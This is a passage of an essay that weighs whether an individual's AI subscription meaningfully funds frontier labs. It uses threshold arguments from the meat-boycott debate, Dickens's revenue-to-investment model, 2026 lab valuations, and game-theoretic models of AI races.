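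This result is more general than the table because it holds wherever the thresholds are and however irregular they are. The proof requires only that extra purchases never lower production and that the level of demand provides no information about where the thresholds are. Budolfson could still challenge the second condition.

Isaacs and colleagues also consider an example of Chignell's that is meant to favor the inefficacy objection. A restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, and its sales have stayed in that range every month for ten years. They calculate that buying 20 sandwiches, or one chicken's worth, still adds more than 0.08 of a chicken in expectation, because 120 months is too short a record to rule out sales leaving that range every decade or two. To get the effect below 0.001, they say, a customer would have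 to be more than 99 percent sure that monthly sales would use between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens.

They also give an argument that doesn't depend on uncertainty about total demand. A million extra chickens in a week would amount to fewer than three per American supermarket, and an average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. If those million purchases add 0.76 of a chicken each on average, some of them must add at least that much. An employee who knows the ordering policy at one New Jersey store may have good reason to think that a purchase there will have a smaller effect than average. But most shoppers have no reason to think that their own purchase is unusual, and it would be strange if its effect depended heavily on a few extra sales in Arizona.

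I'm especially convinced by their reply to the idea that a customer's signal gets lost on its way to the farm. Suppose shops send their orders by carrier pigeon and only a tenth of the pigeons arrive. This reduces the effect of one purchase by 90 percent, and the effect of a million purchases by the same proportion. If about 6 percent of the signal reached the farm, a million extra purchases would lead to only about 60,000 extra birds, far below the estimate of 760,000. Someone who accepts that estimate can't also believe that nearly all signals get lost.

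### What buffers absorb

In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman consider what kind of buffer could protect a farm from a change in demand. If an egg producer refills a warehouse only when it is nearly empty, the buffer is an ordinary threshold, because the producer reacts once customers have used up the stock. If a company loses a certain number of chickens to spoilage because tracking every bird would cost too much, it loses them whether demand is high or low, so the waste doesn't absorb a change in demand. Isaacs and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary grocers. Frugalmart orders the number of chickens it expects to sell, and ProdigalCo orders that number plus a thousand. ProdigalCo throws away far more meat, but an extra sale raises both orders equally.

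McMullen and Halteman also estimate the size of a real threshold. A large American grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year, or 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay a delivery of birds by one day, a shopper has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of changing production by 900 birds. They inferred this from how the industry works and did not trace orders from a shop to a farm.

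Budolfson's observation that ranchers raise as many cattle as they can, whatever the price, doesn't much trouble defenders of this view. Most farms will absorb a small loss and carry on, but in a competitive industry some farms are always barely making enough money to continue, and a slight fall in demand may make one of them close. Hedden adds that a rancher who earns less this year has less to invest next year, and that lower profits discourage newcomers. Hedden suspects that single purchases are most likely to have large effects through such investment decisions.

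A shop's unsold stock carries over just as a lab's money does, so a purchase that misses one threshold can count toward the next. McMullen and Halteman contrast this with voting, where surplus votes don't carry over to the next election.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies to Budolfson by comparing how many people would have to change their behavior to get past the buffer with how many would be willing to if morality required it. If too few are willing, even together they can't get past the buffer, and Chappell thinks it's no flaw in a moral theory that it doesn't ask them to make a pointless effort. If enough are willing, he sees no basis for being so confident that the buffer will hold.

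The second half of this reply seems hasty. Three million cancellations might be enough to make a lab cut its plans, and five million people might be willing to cancel, but a subscriber could still have good evidence that only 100,000 will. Chappell's comparison still shows that people who call their own cancellation futile because a lab's buffers are too large should usually be just as pessimistic about a small boycott.

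### What Budolfson can still say

Hedden raises Budolfson's best remaining reply in a footnote. A customer who knows neither the level of demand nor the position of the thresholds may still know that the two are probably far apart, because the producer planned it that way. Running out of stock often costs a business more than having some left over, so a sensible manager leaves a margin. Such a margin would undermine the proof by Isaacs and colleagues, which assumes that demand and thresholds are independent.

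Hedden doubts that this happens with chickens, because many producers operate independently and none controls or cares much about total demand. That reason is much weaker for AI, because there are only a few frontier labs, and each forecasts demand for its own products and plans its own capacity. McMullen and Halteman's argument about farms on the edge of closing also relies on a large industry with many competitors. Isaacs and colleagues say the chicken market is more like a world with a million separate shops than a world with one, but frontier AI is closer to the world with one shop.

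But a lab can keep its thresholds away from demand only if it can predict demand. The table shows how accurate its predictions would have to be, if *s* is the lab's forecasting error. Suppose the lab places its thresholds as far as possible from the demand it expects, as in the bottom row. If its typical error is a tenth of a step, one purchase has almost no expected effect. If the error is half a step, the expected effect is still 0.99 of an average share.

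Some philosophers remain unconvinced by the replies to Budolfson. In *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, Barrett and Raskoff (2023) judge attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". The case for an average share relies on estimates for whole markets and on reasoning about what a customer knows. The effect would be very hard to measure directly, since most purchases would have no effect even if the theory were right.

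For the ethics of eating meat, a rough answer may be enough. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one would be wrong even if it added only about 0.01 of a chicken. Someone who wants to know how much a subscription affects the AI race needs a more precise estimate, because at 0.01 of an average share, spending $240 would have only the effect that $2.40 would have at a full average share.

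### The facts that would settle it for a lab

Whether a subscriber has close to an average share depends mainly on how large a lab's steps are compared with the uncertainty in its revenue. If a lab buys capacity in $10 billion blocks and its revenue forecasts are typically off by $5 billion, a subscriber has close to an average share wherever the thresholds are. If the forecasts are typically off by only $1 billion, the subscriber's effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to four times an average share, depending on where the thresholds are. Fast growth makes revenue harder to predict, which favors Singer's view. Evidence that labs make smaller adjustments between the big orders, such as renting extra chips for a month or hiring a few more researchers, would also favor it. With steps of $10 million, a forecasting error of $5 million would be enough to give a subscriber close to an average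 share.

The size of each customer's average share also depends on how much a large change in revenue would affect the lab's spending, which the argument doesn't establish. If investors or a parent company would replace all the revenue lost from 42 million subscribers, the lab would place the same order without them, and each subscriber's share of the effect would be zero. If the lab would replace 70 percent of the lost money, each $240 would change its spending by $72.

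For chips that a lab has already ordered, a subscriber is in the situation Budolfson describes. The subscriber might still affect the next contract, because without their subscription the lab would negotiate with slightly less money.

The effect a customer should expect to have depends on what the customer knows. A finance employee at a lab who has seen the revenue forecast and the conditions for the next order might correctly conclude that one more subscription will do nothing. In an unusual year, the same employee might see that revenue is almost exactly on course for a threshold, and that each subscription is worth several times its price. An ordinary subscriber can't tell these years apart, and so has little reason to expect much more or less than an average share of all subscribers' combined effect.

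## The view that growing revenue attracts investment worth more than the payment

Frontier labs get money from investors as well as customers. In early 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors while its customers were paying about $2 billion a month, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*, so that one round brought in about five times a year's revenue at that rate. Some people therefore think a subscription matters more as evidence that AI can be sold than as cash. Investors put more money into a lab when they see more of this evidence, so a $240 subscription might add well over $240 to what the lab can spend. Philosophers who argue about the effect of buying a chicken disagree only about whether a purchase adds much less than its price.

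One reply to the 2024 forum post about cancelling ChatGPT argued that if everyone used the free version and nobody paid, investors would doubt that OpenAI could ever recover the cost of training its models, and they would lose interest. The commenter suggested that subscribers think of themselves as increasing OpenAI's "(real and perceived) ability to monetize its products" by one divided by the number of subscribers, rather than as giving it $20.

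The business professor Scott Galloway made a popular version of the argument in January 2026. *Resist and Unsubscribe* (Galloway, 2026) asked Americans to cancel ChatGPT, Claude and other technology subscriptions for February. Galloway wanted to put pressure on President Trump through the stock market rather than slow AI, but the mechanism is the same. He argued that a 2 percent fall in revenue would matter at OpenAI but not at the cosmetics company L'Oréal, because OpenAI's investors had already paid for years of fast growth.

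Campaigners have estimated how much market value an AI company loses when someone cancels a subscription. Moneywise, a personal-finance site, repeated a calculation that cancelling one $240-a-year ChatGPT plan removes about $10,000, at 40 times revenue. The organizers of QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, told *Raving Against the Machine* that they had caused 200,000 cancellations and cut OpenAI's value by $1.5 billion, or $7,500 per cancellation. OpenAI had no share price at the time, so nobody observed either loss, and both figures come from multiplying lost revenue by a valuation multiple. Galloway's campaign also estimates the lost revenue itself, by assuming that 5 percent of visits to its websites lead to cancellations (Fortune, 2026).

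Also, a $10,000 fall in a lab's value reduces the money it can spend by less than $10,000. A lab gets money from investors only when it sells new shares, and it sells only a small part of itself at a time.

### From revenue to spending

Michael Dickens's October 2025 model, the source of the $0.87 donation for each dollar of subscription, also accounts for the investment that growing revenue attracts. It uses a revenue multiple, a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. The calculation below uses mid-range values for each input.

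1. A dollar of revenue adds about $7 to the lab's valuation. Seven was a typical multiple for a startup in 2025. Anthropic had just raised money at 36 times revenue, but Dickens put the difference down to high hopes for future products.
2. The lab raises and spends 5 to 20 percent of its valuation. At 10 percent, the extra $7 brings in 70 cents.
3. Frontier AI companies spend $66 billion in 2026. The 70 cents is about one part in 94 billion of that.
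4. Cancelling out the harm of all this spending would take 10 to 100 times what the AI safety community spends now, which Dickens put at $30 million to $100 million a year. That gives a range of $300 million to $10 billion, with a geometric midpoint of $1.7 billion. One part in 94 billion of $1.7 billion is about 1.8 cents.

Dickens's published median is 6 cents, more than three times as much. Part of the gap may come from how the middle of each range is chosen, since ordinary averages of the ranges in steps 2 and 4 give 4.7 cents. A revenue multiple of 23 instead of 7 would also give 6 cents. Dickens's program must have used some values higher than the middle values above, or combined them differently. The third step also contains a mistake. Dickens assumed that three companies had raised $63 billion, that this would last 18 months, and that they accounted for half the industry's spending.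 Those assumptions give $84 billion a year, not $66 billion, and correcting this would lower every result by about a fifth.

The mean of $0.87 is more than 14 times the median because the model multiplies several very uncertain numbers. When all of them are high, the product is very large, but when all of them are low, it can't fall below zero. For example, if there were a 90% chance that the right donation was 6 cents and a 10% chance that it was $8.20, the median would be 6 cents and the mean would be 87 cents.

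The ranges in steps 2 and 4 are far too narrow to explain the gap between the mean and the median. If each covers 90 percent of the probability, the mean should be only about 1.5 times the median. Most of the spread must come from somewhere else, perhaps the revenue multiple, since Dickens could see arguments that revenue raises a valuation "hardly at all" and arguments for "a lot". The mean is the right number for an expected effect, but here it depends mostly on how much probability Dickens gave to extreme values.

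### Cause and compensation

The first two steps of the model are about cause and effect: how much more a lab spends because of a dollar of revenue. The last two are about compensation, and they need the much stranger assumption that a known amount of money would make AI safe. (Dickens calls the idea that money alone could do this "clearly false" but uses it to get an answer.)

In *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, a forum thread about switching to a safety-minded lab for a paid AI assistant, one respondent compared a $20 monthly subscription to the company finding a $20 bill on the ground, which assumes the payment attracts no extra investment. The respondent thought that giving $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk, would more than make up for a subscription. That is about 4 cents per dollar spent on the subscription, close to Dickens's median.

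The respondent's more careful rule was that a given percentage increase in safety spending cancels the same percentage increase in AI capabilities spending. With Dickens's figures for both, the rule implies donating only 0.05 to 0.15 cents per dollar spent. But the donor in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* matched two years of payments dollar for dollar, split equally between the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dickens also decided to give a dollar for each dollar spent on Claude, as a round number. None of these amounts is evidence of how a subscription affects the race.

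With Dickens's mid-range inputs, a dollar of revenue attracts only 70 cents of investment, which is less than the payment. The model leaves out the payment itself, which the lab can also spend. Including it brings the extra spending to $1.70.

### The same calculation with 2026 figures

Valuations and revenue have both grown much larger since Dickens wrote. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and that its run rate (the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year) had passed $47 billion. The table compares this round and OpenAI's with Dickens's inputs.

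| | Valuation ÷ yearly revenue | Share of valuation raised | Capital raised per $1 of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens, middling inputs | 7 | 10% | $0.70 |
| Dickens, with Anthropic's 2025 multiple | 36 | 10% | $3.60 |
| OpenAI, early 2026 | 35.5 | 14.3% | $5.08 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 20.5 | 6.7% | $1.38 |

The last column is the product of the other two. The valuation cancels out, leaving the money raised divided by revenue. A high revenue multiple therefore doesn't make a subscription attract more investment if the lab sells a correspondingly smaller stake.

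On these figures, a $240 subscription would have brought Anthropic about $330 of investment and OpenAI about $1,220. Anthropic raised money again when it went public in November. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* reported that Anthropic was seeking up to $90.4 billion, and the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) put the base offering at about $81 billion. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, so the base offering comes to at most about $1.25 per dollar of revenue if revenue didn't fall afterwards. Payments from someone who subscribed throughout the year would have counted in both rounds.

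These results would support the view that investment exceeds the payment if each dollar of revenue attracted an equal share of the money raised, which is a big assumption.

### Average and marginal multiples

The effect of a subscription on Anthropic's valuation depends on how much an extra dollar of revenue adds, which can be much less than the average revenue multiple. Suppose investors would pay $730 billion for Anthropic's models, staff and prospects regardless of this year's revenue, plus $5 for each dollar of current revenue. With $47 billion of revenue, the company is worth $965 billion, or about 20.5 times its revenue. But an extra dollar of revenue adds only $5 to the valuation and, if investors buy the same share of the company as they did in May, about 34 cents of investment.

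Dickens made a correction of this kind by using a multiple of 7 instead of 36, which attributes about a fifth of the valuation to revenue. The same correction to the 2026 figures leaves about 27 cents of new investment per dollar paid to Anthropic and 99 cents per dollar paid to OpenAI. For new investment to exceed the payment, an extra dollar of revenue would have to raise the valuation by at least 20 percent of the average multiple at OpenAI and at least 72 percent at Anthropic. That is quite possible at OpenAI but seems unlikely at Anthropic, whose investors are paying mostly for its future.

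The ratio of valuation to revenue has varied too much to suggest a fixed price for a dollar of sales. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) put OpenAI at 42 times revenue early in the year, 55 percent above Anthropic's multiple, although it gave OpenAI a much lower score for the quality of its revenue. Anthropic's multiple was therefore about 27. Its run rate in February was $14 billion, according to om.co's *Mad Money & The Big AI Race* (2026), which implies a valuation of about $380 billion. By May the run rate had risen by $33 billion and the valuation by about $585 billion, or about $18 for each new dollar of revenue. Revenue growth wasn't the only cause of that increase, because over the same months investors were also revising their expectations of how capable the models would become and how big the market would be.

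An extra dollar of revenue can also attract more investment than the average dollar does if investors care about growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. An investor who expected the same growth rate again would forecast about $123 billion for the following year. A new $240 subscription would raise this forecast by about $1,480, twice its proportional share, because it raises both current revenue and the apparent growth rate.

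But if the same customer had also paid $240 the year before, the two payments together would lower the forecast by about $800, because the earlier payment makes growth look slower, and at this rate of growth that effect is larger than everything the later payment adds. No sensible investor extrapolates this mechanically. Still, Dickens remarks that an extra dollar of revenue is also an extra dollar of growth, and the example shows that this is true of a new customer but not of one who keeps paying the same amount.

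The step from valuation to spending has a similar problem. Dickens assumes that a lab raises a fixed share of its valuation, so a higher valuation means more money. But a lab that wants $65 billion for chips might respond to a higher valuation by selling a smaller stake for the same $65 billion. Existing shareholders would keep more of the company, but the lab's spending wouldn't change. The lab's choice depends on whether it is short of money.

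### What investors are paying for

In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, distinguishes valuing a company, which means working out what its future business is worth, from pricing it by "buzzy metrics" such as the run rate. He thinks that investors price the labs rather than really value them. If he is right, current revenue strongly influences what investors will pay, even if it shouldn't. This would fit his observation in *The Scaling and Profitability Trade off* (Damodaran, 2026) that many venture capitalists want young companies to put growth before profit.

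According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026), investors and the bankers preparing Anthropic's offering applied multiples to the revenue they expected in 2028, which Anthropic projected at $190 billion to $200 billion. Today's sales affect such a valuation only through the forecast. An extra dollar of sales today adds about $4 to the 2028 figure if the forecaster scales up the current run rate, but nothing if the forecaster starts from the number of office workers whose tasks AI might do. In an interview for Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Damodaran attributed trillion-dollar prices in AI to the promise of a huge market, and said that the companies were still struggling to find a business model that works.

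Albergotti (2026), in *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, argues that revenue is a poor guide to which lab will win, since a lab may do better by charging less now and having more users later. Albergotti could work for longer on OpenAI's $20 plan than on Anthropic's before reaching the usage limits, and thought that OpenAI could get more money from its users but had chosen not to. If investors accept this strategy, they will consider the number of users as well as revenue. Someone who stops paying for ChatGPT but keeps using the free version would then remove only part of the evidence that impresses investors.

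The best evidence would compare labs whose revenue beat expectations with similar labs whose revenue disappointed, but there are too few labs for that, so the evidence is limited to a couple of cases. OpenAI missed its own goals for new users and revenue in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Albergotti cites, but raised $122 billion soon afterwards. It might have raised more if it had met those goals, but a miss far larger than any one customer could cause didn't keep investors away.

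Anthropic's case at first seems to support the other side. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August six of Anthropic's backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion, 43 times the revenue it had last disclosed. Damodaran notes that revenue growth then slowed in the third quarter, as OpenAI gained market share, computing capacity ran short and some businesses moved to cheaper models. By October, some investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $16.8 Billion Revenue Shapes Proposed IPO Debate* (2026), and Singh's range before the final pricing was $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

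This is what one would expect if slower sales reduce what investors will pay. But backers have reasons to talk up a company before it goes public, and technology shares were falling for reasons that had little to do with Claude. *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) reports that the NASDAQ index lost close to 6 percent on the Thursday after the November elections. Two weeks later, Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at a price that valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. A 6 percent fall in a $965 billion valuation is $58 billion. At its average multiple in May, Anthropic would have to lose almost 12 million subscribers to lose that much value. Market swings like this make the effect of one subscription impossible to detect, but they don't eliminate it.

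### What one customer adds to the evidence

The forum thread *bregman makes a decent case for boycotting chat gpt* includes the claim that investors are watching OpenAI's subscriber numbers "like hawks". They may be, but they see totals rather than individual subscriptions. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews explanation of how Anthropic calculates its run rate. The company multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. A $20 monthly subscription therefore adds $240, about one part in 196 million of the figure Anthropic published in May. That will almost never change a figure rounded to the nearest billion, but, as in the chicken example, the tiny chance that it raises the rounded figure by a whole billion could make up for this on average.

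Someone who pays $20 for a single month's subscription just before a funding round adds $240 to the run rate. This is one reason om.co compares the run rate to a "fun house mirror". An investor worried about this would want to know how many customers stay.

Evidence also becomes less valuable as it accumulates. When OpenAI introduced its $20 plan in 2023, nobody knew how many people would pay for a chatbot, and the first few million subscribers gave strong evidence that many would. By 2025, according to Galloway, about 5 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users were paying, or some 40 million people. One more subscriber adds very little evidence that people will pay for AI. The commenter who divided OpenAI's ability to earn by its number of subscribers calculated an average, and the latest subscriber probably adds less than that.

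Investors are less sure that labs can make a profit from subscribers. Damodaran argues that a lab that sells subscriptions with unlimited use will quickly lose money, and that this is why Anthropic has moved toward charging by usage. A subscriber who runs long coding jobs every day on a flat fee adds to revenue but lowers the profit margin. An investor who looks at both figures could see this customer as evidence against the business, and would find a subscriber who only asks for recipes twice a week more attractive.

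A business that pays $10 million a year is much easier for investors to notice. Its payment is only about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's May run rate, but it is one of about 1,900 companies that spend more than $1 million a year on Claude, a number in the prospectus that Damodaran considers good news. He considers it bad news that the five largest customers account for a quarter of revenue. Losing one of those five could affect both the forecast and investors' confidence that business customers will stay.

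The researcher's payment may be the least important part of their effect on investment. If investors base their decisions on what they expect AI to be able to do, a published result that a scientist could not have reached without Claude might impress them more than a year of subscription fees, and a paper showing that Claude fails at the same task might discourage them.

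## The view that use is harmless or does good on balance

Michael Dickens's estimate counts the money a subscriber brings to a lab, but not what the lab spends serving that subscriber, what the subscriber does with the product, or how careful the lab is. People who think their own use does no harm usually point to one of these three omissions. Some say heavy users cost a lab more than they pay. Researchers say the work they do with AI matters more than the $20 a month they pay for it. And some customers who switch labs hope to strengthen the more careful one.

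### Heavy use on a flat fee

One reply to the 2024 forum post about cancelling ChatGPT recommended using it as much as possible instead, because a heavy user probably costs OpenAI money. On a flat-fee plan this can be true. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses $5 worth of computing leaves the lab $15 better off, ignoring other costs, but a subscriber who runs coding jobs all day and uses $60 worth leaves it $40 worse off. In that case, a hostile heavy user would hurt the lab more than someone who cancels.

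A lab can lose billions of dollars while making money on nearly every subscriber, because its losses include the cost of training and research. According to a boycott appeal from February 2026, OpenAI was spending $3 for every $1 it earned and was expected to lose $14 billion that year. Those figures don't show that most customers cost the company more to serve than they pay.

Anthropic's customers as a group seem to pay far more than they cost. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter, so costs were about 89 cents per dollar of revenue. If those costs include all of Anthropic's compute, and the 27 percent ceiling still applied that quarter, serving paying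 customers took at most 24 cents of compute per dollar they paid.

Even with an average like this, many subscribers can lose the lab money. But there are probably fewer of them than people think, because people tend to value usage at list prices. Someone on a $20 plan who uses $80 of AI at list prices may believe that the lab has lost $60. At 24 cents per dollar of list price, the computing would cost the lab about $19, so it would roughly break even.

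Labs also limit how much a subscriber can use, and they can tighten the limits or charge by usage if heavy users become too expensive. A lab that keeps its limits generous presumably expects something in return, such as a larger share of the market. Anyone who thinks $240 of revenue is too little to affect a lab should think the same of a $480 loss. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

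### Customers and researchers need the same chips

The argument is better if it's about chips. When a lab can't get as many as it wants, serving customers may leave less computing time for its researchers. In Gan's model of racing labs, taking one percentage point of a lab's compute away from capability research delays the lab in reaching its goal by 0.11 months, a little over three days. If the lab runs $50 billion worth of compute a year, a subscriber who used $60 worth a month, all of it taken from research, would delay the lab by about 0.4 seconds. This delay is tiny, but so is the effect of the subscriber's payment, which works in the opposite direction.

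The labs' own researchers want the chips that customers use. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher's AI use had risen from $14 a day in late March to $2,400 a day at list prices, as much as a $20-a-month subscriber pays in ten years. With demand growing that fast, researchers might take over the chips that a heavy user frees by cancelling, which could even speed up research slightly in the short run.

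But if too many customers turn up at once, a lab can slow down their answers or lower their limits, and then one heavy user takes computing from other customers rather than from research. Anthropic seems to protect its research this way. According to Gan, paying customers took at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, while its revenue was growing very fast. These figures don't prove that research got more, because they are upper limits and the rest of the compute also served free users and Anthropic's own staff. Still, if customers were crowding out researchers, the customers' share should have risen.

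Once a lab has enough chips, heavy use also no longer slows it down. Kahn points out that Anthropic has to pay for its computing whether or not customers use it. If demand fell short of what the company had ordered, an extra customer's use would run on idle chips, and nearly all of that customer's payment would be a gain for the company.

Unlike the load on the chips, the payment carries over to later years. OpenAI also claims that use itself has a lasting benefit. Friar writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that better products lead to more "demand, usage, and learning", which the company then uses to improve its chips, models and products. Someone who runs pointless jobs all day to cost OpenAI money would still add to the demand in its figures.

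None of this applies to customers who pay by usage. A business that spends $10 million a year this way normally pays more than the lab spends on computing to serve it, however heavily it uses the model.

### Free users

Someone on the forum who used the free version of ChatGPT asked whether to stop. Leaving would save OpenAI the cost of answering their questions, but it might also make investors less confident. Which effect is larger depends on how much investors care about users who don't pay.

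Suppose investors had attributed a tenth of OpenAI's valuation of about $850 billion in early 2026 to its roughly 760 million free users. Each free user would then account for about $112 of the valuation. OpenAI raised about 14 percent of its valuation in that funding round, so each would account for about $16 of the new money. A person who asks a few questions a week could easily cost less than $16 a year to serve, while someone who uses up the free allowance every day could cost more. But I made up the one-tenth share, and one more free user among hundreds of millions should add less than the average.

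OpenAI has also begun to run advertisements, so free users can now bring in money directly, and those who use ChatGPT more can see more ads. Free use therefore isn't a reliable way to cost a lab money either, although it probably helps the lab less than a subscription does.

### When the work is worth more than the payment

Another person in the 2024 discussion found that ChatGPT made their team much more productive, and thought this outweighed the "very modest effect" of the subscription. For someone who works on AI safety, we can estimate how large a gain would outweigh that effect.

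At Dickens's average of $0.87 per dollar, offsetting a $240 subscription takes a $209 donation. Suppose that a safety researcher costs $150,000 a year to employ and does as much good as a $150,000 donation. To offset its own harm, the subscription then has to raise the researcher's output by only 0.14 percent, or about three hours' work a year. At Dickens's median of 6 cents per dollar, it has to save about 12 minutes a year. Even if the average were ten times too low, the subscription would have to save only about half an hour a week.

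The result is very different for someone who uses AI as heavily as OpenAI's researchers. An outside researcher paying list prices for that much use would spend $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Offsetting that would take $522,000, so the researcher would have to get about four and a half times as much done as without AI.

Nobody has good evidence of gains that large. OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift in August 2026, but this measures how long the agents worked rather than what they achieved. In its November report, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That is a more useful measure, but it doesn't show how much faster whole projects go. Comparing researchers who have AI with researchers who don't would be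 better, but such experiments are very hard to run accurately, and researchers' own estimates may be too generous.

For an ordinary subscription, the threshold is so low that the size of the gain hardly matters. The case for paying depends on whether the work reduces risk at all, and on whether the researcher could have done it equally well with a free or older model, because only the improvement over the next best tool counts.

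Some safety research also makes AI more capable. In Gan's model of how labs divide their compute, a regulator has to commit to a fixed division without knowing how safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing this raises the probability of catastrophe by at most about 1 percentage point compared with an informed choice. If it does, the increase is 7 to 11 points. A researcher who uses Claude to make models follow instructions better may therefore do less good than one would expect from the hours saved, because a lab can sell that improvement too.

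Labs may also respond to better safety research by moving faster. Gan calculates that if safety research became 25 percent more productive and labs kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would put more of their compute into capability research once it was less dangerous, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent. About three quarters of the benefit would remain.

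Another commenter doubted that donations could make up for a subscription, because safety projects seemed to be short of people rather than money. If so, the case for using the tools is stronger, because extra output from a skilled researcher is worth more than a donation of the same size.

The person who had called for cancelling disliked this reasoning and compared it to that of an animal activist who eats factory-farmed meat to save time for activism. They agreed, though, that the naive math supported it. I think the comparison is useful mainly as a warning that people tend to overrate their own work. But a safety researcher who overrates their work tenfold would still do more good than harm with a $20 plan if the tool saved half an hour a week. This argument doesn't apply to a subscriber who uses AI for recipes.

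### Leads and rivals

The argument that customers should support the more careful lab depends on risk falling when that lab gets stronger. Economists and philosophers have built models of AI races in which risk sometimes does not fall.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner gets 1 if its AI succeeds, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

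Suppose everybody knows the capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the runner-up, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by setting its own just below 0.3. It would then have almost a 30 percent chance of success, and it gets nothing from losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.2, because the runner-up would then need a level below zero to win. The probability of disaster is then 80 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

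So the risk depends on the size of the lead. If the leader's capability rises by 0.1, the probability of disaster falls from 80 to 70 percent. If the runner-up's rises by 0.1 instead, the probability rises to 90 percent. It reaches 100 percent when the two are level, and the runner-up has to gain more than 0.4 in total before it falls below the original 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know about each other. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

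| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in every row. The teams are also safest when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has more reason to take risks.

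In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe rises with the number of racing labs, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Customers might therefore reduce the risk if they concentrated on one lab until another dropped out, no matter which lab dropped out.

All the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have the same attitude to risk, so its model can't show what happens when one is more careful. The teams also choose only once, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes, questions about watching rivals and coordinating over time don't arise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) follows two firms over time. In one of its equilibria, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what is safe and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Helping the follower could shorten that pause.

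### Helping the more careful lab

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster improve with the compute it spends on safety, but they can get worse as its AI becomes more powerful. The number theta measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. If theta is 2, a 1 percent improvement in performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 2 percent. They then work out which strategies no lab would want to abandon, and how cheaper compute changes those strategies.

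In this model, money that reaches every lab equally isn't always harmful. If two identical labs both get cheaper compute, the effect on the risk of disaster depends on theta. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. Doubling both kinds of spending then makes disaster more likely when theta is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. For example, a 75 percent chance of avoiding disaster falls to 68 percent if theta is 2 and rises to 78 percent if theta is 0.5.

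When only one lab gets a subsidy, a small subsidy can increase the danger by intensifying the race. A large enough subsidy always reduces the danger, because the favored lab gets far enough ahead to be careful. Much the same happens to the runner-up in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Subsidizing the more careful lab often helps if it is much more careful than its rival, but can do harm if it is only somewhat more careful. In one example from Jensen and colleagues, one lab thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as its rival does, and subsidizing the less worried lab is safer at every value of theta they show. A lab that worries less about disaster is quicker to sacrifice safety when it falls behind, so helping the careful lab can increase the danger from its rival more than it reduces the danger from the careful lab.

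Some invented numbers show how this can happen, and why it matters who can cause a disaster:

| | Careful lab avoids disaster | Rival avoids disaster | Careful lab wins | Safe if either lab can cause a disaster | Safe if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 95% | 80% | 50% | 76% | 87.5% |
| Help for the careful lab | 97% | 75% | 60% | 73% | 88.2% |
| Help for the rival | 94% | 84% | 40% | 79% | 88.0% |

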